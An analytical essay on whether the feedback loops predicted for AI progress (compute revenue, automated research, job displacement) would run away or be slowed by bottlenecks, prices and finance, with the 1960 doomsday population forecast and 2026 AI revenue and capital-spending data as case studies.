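# What could slow the runaway feedback loops predicted for AI

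## What makes a feedback loop run away, and what damps it?

A feedback loop is a chain of causes through which a change amplifies or reduces itself. Engineers call the amplifying kind positive feedback and the reducing kind negative feedback, regardless of whether the result is good or bad. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence, both hopeful and fearful, depend on a positive loop in which each advance in AI leads to a bigger one. How far such a loop goes depends on its strength and on its brakes, meaning anything that weakens the loop as it runs.

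Three loops come up most often. In the money loop, AI companies spend revenue from their models on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. More compute means better models and more copies of them at work, which bring in more revenue. In the research loop, AI does part of the work of improving AI, and the improved AI then does more of that work or does it better. This idea goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the money loop as better supported by evidence than the research loop.

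The third loop is the displacement spiral. Firms replace workers with AI, the displaced workers spend less, and firms that lose sales as a result automate further to protect their margins. The best-known version is in CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay written as an investment memo from June 2028 and presented as a scenario, not a prediction. The essay calls the spiral a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake", using "negative" to mean harmful. In engineering terms the loop is positive, because layoffs lead to more layoffs.

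### Gain

A public-address system howls because of positive feedback. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. Each trip takes time, so the volume climbs in steps. Ord (2026) calculates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a step lasts about a tenth of a second when the microphone and speaker are thirty metres apart. The howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power. A technician who turns the volume down on hearing the howl supplies negative feedback, because more noise then leads to less amplification.

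The gain of a feedback loop is how much of a change returns after one trip round the loop. It determines whether a cough into the microphone rings faintly or builds into a howl. If the cough has a strength of 1 and the gain is 0.5, it returns as 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, and the cough and its returns add up to 2. For a gain g, the total is 1 + g + g² + g³ + …, which equals 1/(1−g) when g is between 0 and 1. At a gain of 1.1, each return is larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

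| Trips round the loop | Total at gain 0.5 | Total at gain 0.9 | Total at gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 4.69 | 7.72 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.86 | 18.53 |
| Without end | 2 | 10 | no limit |

In the early rows, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are close. After two trips they are 2.71 and 3.31, and an observer with slightly noisy measurements would struggle to tell the two loops apart, even though the first total approaches 10 and the second grows without limit.

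A positive feedback loop need not run away. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review for earth scientists, describes the belief that it must as a fairly common misconception, and the climate is a counterexample. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. LibreTexts' *Feedbacks*, a textbook chapter, puts the gain of that loop at 0.50, enough on its own to double an initial warming. But warming also changes the atmosphere's temperature profile so that more heat escapes to space, a negative loop with a gain of −0.19. Together the two loops have a gain of 0.31, which multiplies the initial warming by about 1.45 instead of 2.

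Roe and the textbook both use "gain" for the total amplification, 1/(1−g), and "feedback factor" for the returning share, g, while some climate researchers use "gain" for the returning share. The returning share is easier to work with because, unlike amplifications, shares can be added when several loops act on the same thing. In Roe's example, one loop on its own amplifies a change 1.5 times and another doubles it. Their shares are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so together they amplify the change sixfold.

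The same reduction in gain lowers the final total far more in a strong loop than in a weak one. Cutting the gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 10 to 5, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the total by only an eighth, from 1.43 to 1.25.

### Three things "runaway" can mean

In the mildest sense, a shock ends up larger than it began and then things settle. A modest version of the displacement spiral requires only this. At a gain of 0.5, a first wave of 100,000 layoffs would grow to 200,000 in total. A spiral with no brake is a much stronger claim, because the gain would have to reach 1 and stay there. In CitriniResearch's scenario, however, AI also improves every quarter, so new shocks keep arriving from outside the spending loop. Unemployment could then keep rising with a gain well below 1, but better AI would be driving the rise and the fall in spending would only amplify it.

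"Runaway" can also mean growth that pays for itself at a steady rate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from a research institute in Oxford, has a simple numerical case. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once it has 400 units it produces 40, reinvests 4, and again grows by 1%. It can go on like that for as long as nothing gets in the way, and it never speeds up. The money loop needs this much: revenue from one round of compute has to pay for a next round that is larger in the same proportion. (Outside investors can keep compute growing for a while without it, but then the loop is not what is paying.)

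The form of the research loop that alarms people needs a growth rate that keeps rising. If 400 units of input in the example instead produced 80 of output, and 800 produced 320, the growth rate would go from 1% to 2% to 4%. Human population growth has sped up in a similar way. By Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, apparently because a larger population had more people finding better ways to grow food. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

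Some models go further and have AI ability reach infinity at a definite date. Ord traces a simple version to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. It assumes that AI researchers run on computers and that each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many fit within four years. Ord proves that this cannot happen if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the growth per round, and thinks such a minimum very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. With a minimum time and a constant proportional improvement per round, growth would speed up for a while and then level off at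 a fast but steady rate.

Even in the tamer cases, the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. At a gain of 1.1, the returning signal doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes under a second for the microphone, but more than fourteen years for a loop in which each round requires a data centre that takes two years to build.

### Elasticity and the product rule

Gain is useful for describing a single shock, but to describe growth, economists usually use elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another with everything else held fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y/∂log X, so if Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity is a. Doubling X multiplies Y by about 1.4 if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 4 if it is 2.

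Cunningham and colleagues draw the research loop as a set of arrows, each with an elasticity. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum of the strengths of the loops that run in parallel. In a made-up example, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI ability) raises AI ability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in ability raises the pace of new discoveries by 0.8%, so that loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find. If that path contributes 0.3, the total is 0.7.

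The total falls into one of three regimes:

- Below one, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. At 0.7, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a fifth.
- At exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential.
- Above one, the growth rate climbs, which is self-sustaining acceleration. At 1.2, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%.

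Progress continues even when the total elasticity is below one. At 0.5, the level still rises with the square of time, which could matter a good deal. This threshold is easy to confuse with the one for gain, since both are one. A total elasticity above one is the more demanding condition because it means the growth rate itself rises, whereas a constant gain above one makes a change grow at a steady rate with each trip around the loop.

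The strengths of a loop's links multiply, so one very weak link makes the whole loop weak even if the others are strong. If better AI had no effect on the pace of discovery, that link's strength would be zero, and so would the strength of the whole research loop. The strengths of separate loops add, so two loops that would each die out alone can together pass the threshold of one. When several stocks build up at once, such as methods, chips and data, a matrix calculation replaces simple addition, but the threshold is still one.

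Elasticities also change as a loop runs, and most questions about brakes are about how they change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which their total rises above one for a time and then falls back below it.

### Four kinds of brake

A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can only improve one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that step to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the total would stay at 50% until somebody improved the other step.

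Diminishing returns can slow progress even when every input is plentiful, because the easy gains have already been made. From outside, this can look like a shortage of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues give as one example the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. If such a program already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, no amount of research can more than double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have a long way to go, so how much diminishing returns slow progress varies a lot with what researchers are working on.

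Prices can also damp a feedback loop. In 80,000 Hours' account of a world with very capable AI but no capable robots, people eventually have as much AI advice as they can use. The revenue from one more chip then drops below the cost of making it, so companies have no reason to buy more. But prices can also weaken a brake, because a high price for a scarce input encourages producers to make more of it.

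Institutions are the least predictable of the four, because people decide what they do. An 80,000 Hours article argues that the tax system could damp the displacement spiral, because taxes take about a quarter of GDP and most of that is paid out as welfare, which would support spending while employment fell. The article doesn't estimate how much of the lost spending this would replace. Institutions can also strengthen a loop, for instance by subsidising the chips.

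### S-curves and overshoot

Exponential growth flattens into an S-curve when the damping strengthens as the loop grows. The standard equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where A is the growing quantity, k its unhindered growth rate and K the ceiling. If k is 50% a year, A grows at 49.5% a year when it is at a hundredth of K, 25% at half of K, and 5% at nine tenths of K.

*Exploring S-Shaped Growth* (Martin, 1996), a teaching paper from MIT, models a population of rabbits on a farm with a fixed supply of water. At first the birth rate is three times the death rate, and the population grows exponentially. As the population grows, each rabbit has less water and the death rate rises. Growth starts to slow around month 10 and has almost stopped by month 15, at about 500 rabbits. The water limit existed from the first day but had no visible effect at first. A long run of smooth exponential growth in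 AI revenue or ability is therefore weak evidence that no limit exists.

Martin holds that sustained exponential growth cannot exist in the real world, and Forethought likewise treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve. Neither claim establishes where the ceiling is, so both are weak evidence that growth is about to slow. Ord allows that AI ability might level off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, in which case the runaway model would have been right about everything people cared about before then. He also warns that returns measured over a finite stretch cannot settle whether a process will explode.

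The rabbits approach their limit smoothly because thirst acts at once. When a brake acts late, the system overshoots its limit and then swings above and below it, as the University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* explains. Suppose a quantity starts at 10, would grow by 50% a round if unhindered, and has a limit of 100. With an immediate brake, it climbs towards 100 and never passes it. If the brake responds to the level two rounds earlier, the quantity reaches about 137 in the ninth round and falls to about 73 by the fourteenth. Companies face this risk when they order data centres years before they know the demand for them. So do workers in CitriniResearch's scenario, where government help lags behind the job losses.

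Overshoot can also lower the limit itself. The University of Leeds' *Delay, Overshoot And Collapse* gives the example of a herd that outgrows its pasture and destroys the grass, so the population collapses instead of settling back to its old ceiling. In the money loop, the equivalent of the pasture would be investors' willingness to lend. If a glut of data centres bankrupted the lenders who funded it, there could be less money for the next round of investment than there was before the boom.

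## What evidence would show that a brake is weak or missing?

A claim that a chip shortage will slow AI down is hard to judge unless somebody says in advance what would count against it, and so is a claim that nothing will slow it. Each of the five tests below could give a different kind of evidence that a brake is weak, or evidence that it is strong.

| Test | Points to a weak brake | Points to a strong brake |
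|---|---|---|
| Hold an outside input fixed | Growth carries on at nearly the same rate | Growth slows sharply |
| Follow the input's price and its share of costs | Both stay flat or fall while the loop grows | Both rise |
| Look at places where someone withheld the input | Those without it keep pace | Those without it fall behind |
| Check whether the loop produces more of the input | Supply grows as fast as the loop's demand | Supply grows at its own, slower pace |
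| Compare the brake's speed with the loop's | Several rounds pass before the brake acts | The brake acts within a round |

Holding an input fixed is the cleanest test of whether a shortage of it would slow progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's methods improve by 10% a quarter while the compute for its experiments also grows. If the laboratory freezes that compute and its methods still improve by 9% a quarter, a shortage of compute would hardly slow it. If the rate drops to 3%, most of the improvement depended on growth in compute. Companies rarely run this experiment on purpose, so outsiders usually have to compare periods in which the input grew at different speeds. Steady progress alone is weak evidence that a brake is missing, because growing inputs may be sustaining it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades while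 chip companies kept expanding their research. Delays can also spoil the test, because a company that stops ordering chips today will keep receiving them for months.

Prices are easier to observe. Suppose a firm spends $50 million a year on electricity and the price doubles. Its bill falls to $30 million if it can switch to something else and cut its use by 70%, but rises to $90 million if it can cut its use by only 10%. So a higher price shows that the input is scarce, and a larger share of costs shows that buyers cannot easily replace it.

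Perry (2026), in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*, recalls a well-known bet that used prices as evidence of scarcity. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon predicted that chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would get cheaper over the next decade, and Paul Ehrlich, a professor of population studies, predicted that they would get more expensive. Simon won, but the result is limited evidence because metal prices swing with recessions and ten years is a short trial. Prices are also misleading when sellers ration. If a chip maker has a two-year waiting list but doesn't raise its prices, its chips are still scarce. A price can also fall because the loop has stalled and demand has fallen.

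Sometimes a government or a supplier cuts one group off from an input, which creates a rough experiment on how much that input matters. Chinese laboratories short of advanced chips are the obvious example in AI. But the group may still get some of the input by other routes, or may copy rivals who have plenty. Successful copying shows that a follower can manage without the input, but it is poor evidence that the leader could.

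The rabbits in the previous section drank water but never made any, so their limit stayed fixed. People eat food but also invent better ways to grow it, so food is a weaker brake on people than water was on the rabbits. A loop that produces some of its own input may still run short. If its demand for electricity doubles every year, a one-off 20% increase in supply from better AI delays the shortage by only about three months.

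Whether a brake is fast enough depends on how long the loop takes to complete a round. If a law takes two years to pass and each round takes three months, the loop completes eight rounds before the law takes effect. At a gain of 1.5 per round, the change returning after the eighth round is about 26 times the original. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report theirs. It differs from the doubling time, which most growth charts show. A loop that doubles its input in each one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its input in each two-second round. But a brake that takes a second and a half to respond would act before the slower loop finished its first round and after the faster loop had finished one.

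### The population forecast of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that sent the world's population to infinity on 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. The curve assumed that growth per head rises as the population rises, because people who can communicate are able to work together against nature. With slight rounding, their formula was:

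population = 179 billion ÷ years left until late 2026

For 1960, this formula gives a population of 2.7 billion, while the real figure was about 3 billion. The population doubles whenever the number of years left halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied pace as a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016, and every six months by the end of 2025. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way.

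The forecast annoyed demographers. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts part of a *Science* news report, quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the forecast first lost accuracy in about 1993. At the halfway point, in 1994, the real population was above the forecast, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The two then diverged quickly. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the real number at about 8.3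 billion in October 2026.

Falling birth rates slowed population growth. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, as Shendruk notes. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, but the formula went on looking right for another quarter of a century. In 1968 the population grew by 2.1%, its highest rate, while the formula predicted only 1.7%, so the real population was still moving further above the predicted one. The formula's growth rate passed 2.1% around 1980 and kept climbing while the real one fell, but the real population stayed above the prediction until the 1990s. Someone who tracked only the number of people would have noticed the brake about 25 years later than someone who tracked the growth rate.

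Even the most careful analysis of the 24 estimates could not have revealed this brake in advance, because they scattered around the curve by about 7%. For example, a brake that rises with the fourth power of population and stops growth altogether at 10 billion would have lowered the growth rate by less than 1% at 3 billion people, far too little to detect in data that rough. At 8 billion, the same brake would have lowered the growth rate by 41%.

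Even this example overstates how much the data could show, because it assumes that crowding slowed population growth. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. A population count for the year 1000 can't show how many children couples would want in 1990. Birth records would have been more useful, since birth rates in much of Europe had fallen a long way before 1960.

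The paper did discuss such a brake, a "peoplo-stat" that people would have to build to control births. It estimated that holding the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek and meant to get people to act. On this reading, the main lesson is that past data are a bad guide to any system that can regulate itself. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot also quotes, blames extrapolation from "historically exceptional circumstances". Both explanations seem right, and both apply to AI, where the data cover a few unusual years and the people involved can change course.

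### The scaling wall of 2024

Observers missed a brake in the population case, but in late 2024 many overestimated one in AI. Until then the main way to improve a language model had been a larger "pretraining" run, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and Bloomberg reported disappointments at Google and Anthropic too. Commentators began writing that AI had hit a wall. One suspected cause was a shortage of good human-written text.

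OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 37% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4o, so the larger training run had improved the results. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87%. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. They learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had shown the first of them, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports that scaling had hit a wall.

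The claim about pretraining may well have been right, at least for the methods and data of the time, but it was a mistake to extend it to AI progress as a whole. Two of the five tests would have given reason for caution. Ability kept rising without a matching increase in pretraining, so pretraining was less essential than it had seemed. The loop had also begun to produce its own training material. A model can write thousands of solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program can mark them, without anyone having to write more text. Ord wrote in August 2026 that much of the recent progress in AI had relied on this kind of training. Over the same period, the time horizons measured by the research group METR grew exponentially or perhaps faster. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time.

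The brake could still partly work on tasks that need human judgement to grade because no program can mark them. Ord thinks AI performance on these tasks may plateau. If it does, the gap between performance on these tasks and performance in mathematics or coding should widen. Steady gains on human-graded tasks would be evidence that the brake is weak there too.

### Two bad inferences

The fact that nothing grows for ever doesn't show that a particular case of growth will stop soon. Dorn made this mistake in his jibe. Other demographers objected, indisputably, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. This rules out an infinite population, but the formula's doubling time reaches nine months only in 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion. The brake was certain to exist, but it would have made no difference at any population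 the world has come near.

A runaway model of AI could be right over a very large range before it fails near its ceiling. Ord expects such a model to break down sooner than an exponential one, though not necessarily at a lower level of ability. The population formula lasted about 35 years beyond its data, but it did poorly in the range it covered because those years contained only about one doubling. A similar formula for AI might last three years and cover ten doublings, which most people would call a success.

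The possible ceilings are also far apart. Ord's list ranges from the limits of intelligence itself, to the best that silicon chips or neural networks could achieve, to defects in whichever AI starts the process. If ability doubles every year, a ceiling a thousand times above today's level is ten years away and one a million times above it is twenty. Somebody has to measure the distance to a particular ceiling to justify saying that progress will reach it soon. That is possible for the chip programs in the previous section that already run at half of their best possible efficiency, but nobody has done it for AI ability in general.

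The opposite error is to conclude that no brake exists because none is visible. The lack of a visible brake is strong evidence only if a brake would probably have shown up by now. Suppose the probability that a certain brake exists starts at 50%, and the data so far show no sign of it. If an existing brake would have had an 80% chance of showing up, the probability that it exists falls to about 17%. If the chance was only 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%. The population data before 1958 were like the second case, and so are consumer spending figures from a period with few AI layoffs. Those spending figures are therefore weak evidence that the displacement spiral has "no natural brake".

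Measurements of the loop's strength have a similar weakness, because a total elasticity above one today may not last. Ord still counts it as limited evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how much shorter each round could get.

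## Does AI earn enough to pay for its next round of computing power?

In the money loop, more capable AI brings in revenue and raises investor confidence, which leads to more capital spending (money that companies put into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres). That spending buys more compute, which is used to make AI more capable. The loop was clearly running in 2026, but investors and lenders were covering a large part of the cost because they expected more revenue later.

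OpenAI and Anthropic appear to earn most of the revenue from the most capable models. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, adds up the two companies' annualised revenue, which is recent sales extrapolated to a full year.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the row above, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
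| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026. The companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn against taking the exact dates literally.

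OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the whole market has slowed, because customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its share prospectus shows actual revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

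Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its sales now seem to cover that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's sales reached an annual rate of $50 billion only in the autumn, so its compute cost more than its customers paid over the whole year.

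Most of the data centres belong to larger companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Most AI chips probably do not serve the leading laboratories either, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues, so capital spending is less closely tied to gains in AI ability than the totals suggest.

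### When the loop speeds up by itself

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the money loop to accelerate with no help from AI doing research:

(elasticity of output to ability) × (elasticity of ability to training compute + elasticity of ability to data) > 1

"Output" can mean the whole economy's GDP or one company's revenue. The formula assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in compute and in data. If the three elasticities were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the total would be 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6, and revenue and compute would keep growing but at a falling rate.

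The weak point in the money loop is the step from compute to ability. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Their estimate implies that the score has risen by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If one 15-point gain cost $1 billion of compute, the next would cost $10 billion and the third $100 billion. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these costs, but the loop alone doesn't produce those improvements.

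The index's scale is arbitrary, so equal gains in score could still bring in increasing amounts of money. On these figures, and leaving data aside, each extra point has to raise revenue by about 17% for the loop to accelerate. According to Epoch AI, the score of the best models has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Combined with the revenue table, this implies that revenue rose by about 12% per point in 2025 and 15% in the first part of 2026. The loop's totals are 0.72 and 0.94, both below the threshold of one, though the 2026 figure is close.

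This rough calculation probably overstates the strength of the loop, because some of the revenue growth came from people adopting abilities that already existed. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. They also think the jump in 2026 may have been a one-off, caused by coding agents becoming widely useful around the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue made a similar jump after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The calculation could also understate the loop, because it ignores data and because another threshold like the one for coding agents could raise the value of a point again.

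### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* puts the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. The decline may slow, because models below a certain size are probably too small to have a given ability.

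Revenue is price times use. If a company passes a 13-fold cost reduction on to its customers, its revenue from that level of ability grows only if they use it more than 13 times as much. Economists express this with the price elasticity of demand, here the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price:

| Price elasticity of demand | Use after a 13-fold price fall | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as much | falls by 40% |
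| 1.0 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 21.7 times as much | rises by 67% |

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use has grown fast enough to keep total spending on compute rising even as its unit cost falls. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But total spending includes both old and new abilities. A customer who pays more this year may be paying for an agent that can finish a project, while the chatbot answers that impressed people in 2023 bring in almost nothing. The total therefore can't show whether demand for any one ability has grown enough to offset its falling price. If it hasn't, the companies need new abilities to replace lost revenue as well as to add more.

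A price cut doesn't weaken the loop as long as demand grows enough to keep chips fully used. If a chip can answer 13 times as many questions and each answer sells for a thirteenth of the old price, a fully used chip earns the same as before. The loop weakens when customers run out of questions worth asking at the new price, which is hard for outsiders to see until chips sit idle.

### Competitors and customers take a share

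Companies pass on so much of the saving because of competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If a company stopped improving its model, its customers could soon get a comparable one for almost nothing.

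The leading companies' models are also rated close to one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other. With a 25-point gap, voters would choose the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. Anthropic's 79-point lead over the Chinese company DeepSeek corresponds to about 61%. Votes on short answers may understate the difference on a week-long programming task, where a small edge in reliability matters more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so near-equal ratings do not seem to have led to near-equal sales yet.

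Competition lowers the profit on each sale, which leaves less money for chips, but it also pushes every company to buy more chips to keep up. The second effect could well be larger as long as investors are willing to fund the purchases.

Users also get much of AI's value without paying for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), who offered people money to give up AI chatbots and inferred from their choices how much the chatbots were worth to them. The estimated benefit to users was well above the companies' revenue. Companies can't spend that benefit on data centres unless they turn it into revenue. They could do so later through advertising, which OpenAI told Forlini is "scaling rapidly", or through higher prices, but open-weight models limit how far prices can rise.

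### When cash flow runs out

Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for their data centres with the money their businesses made. Epoch AI fitted trends to five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, was growing by about 23% a year, and their capital spending by about 70%. If those trends continued, their combined spending would overtake their combined cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moves that point to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter.

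Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%. Epoch AI's trends suggested that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. In October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the building boom had already pushed both companies' free cash flow below zero.

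If both trends continued after the crossing, outside money would have to cover about 28% of capital spending a year later and 48% after two years. The companies can raise a good deal of money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares and Amazon issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its working life. If $100 billion of chips last four years, the cash leaves at once but only $25 billion comes off the first year's profit, so a fall in profits would be a late warning sign. The crossing would not stop the loop by itself, but it would give lenders and shareholders a say in how fast the loop runs.

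The AI laboratories have depended on outside investors for longer. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Those expectations differ sharply by company. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both the target and its valuation.

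### What lenders charge, and who guarantees the loans

The case that finance is not the limit for now rests mainly on Anthropic. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, the company announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The largest piece is a $34.5 billion loan to a separate company, set up for the purpose, that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the loss on two of the loan's three parts:

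| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

A credit spread is the extra interest that a borrower pays over a safer one, and it shows how worried lenders are. The A2 and B rates differ by 2.75 percentage points, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. The guarantee accounts for part of this gap, and the rest is because B is repaid last. At Lake Mariner, a data centre in the same plan, lenders charged 7.75% even though Google had promised to step in if the tenant stopped paying. Lenders were willing to fund these projects but did not treat them as safe.

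Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. That seems right for late 2026, but Anthropic is a favourable case. Its revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of the year, and the loans are too new to show whether it will repay them. Because of the guarantees, most of the lenders were also relying largely on Broadcom and Google. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity this way by the end of 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the figure given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that would cost about $760 billion, and guarantees on that scale would strain even the strongest suppliers.

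This is one form of what critics call circular financing, in which suppliers help fund their customers' purchases. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, yet no outside customer has paid for anything. The investment can still be sensible if outside customers arrive later, but until then, sales to the laboratory are weak evidence of demand for AI.

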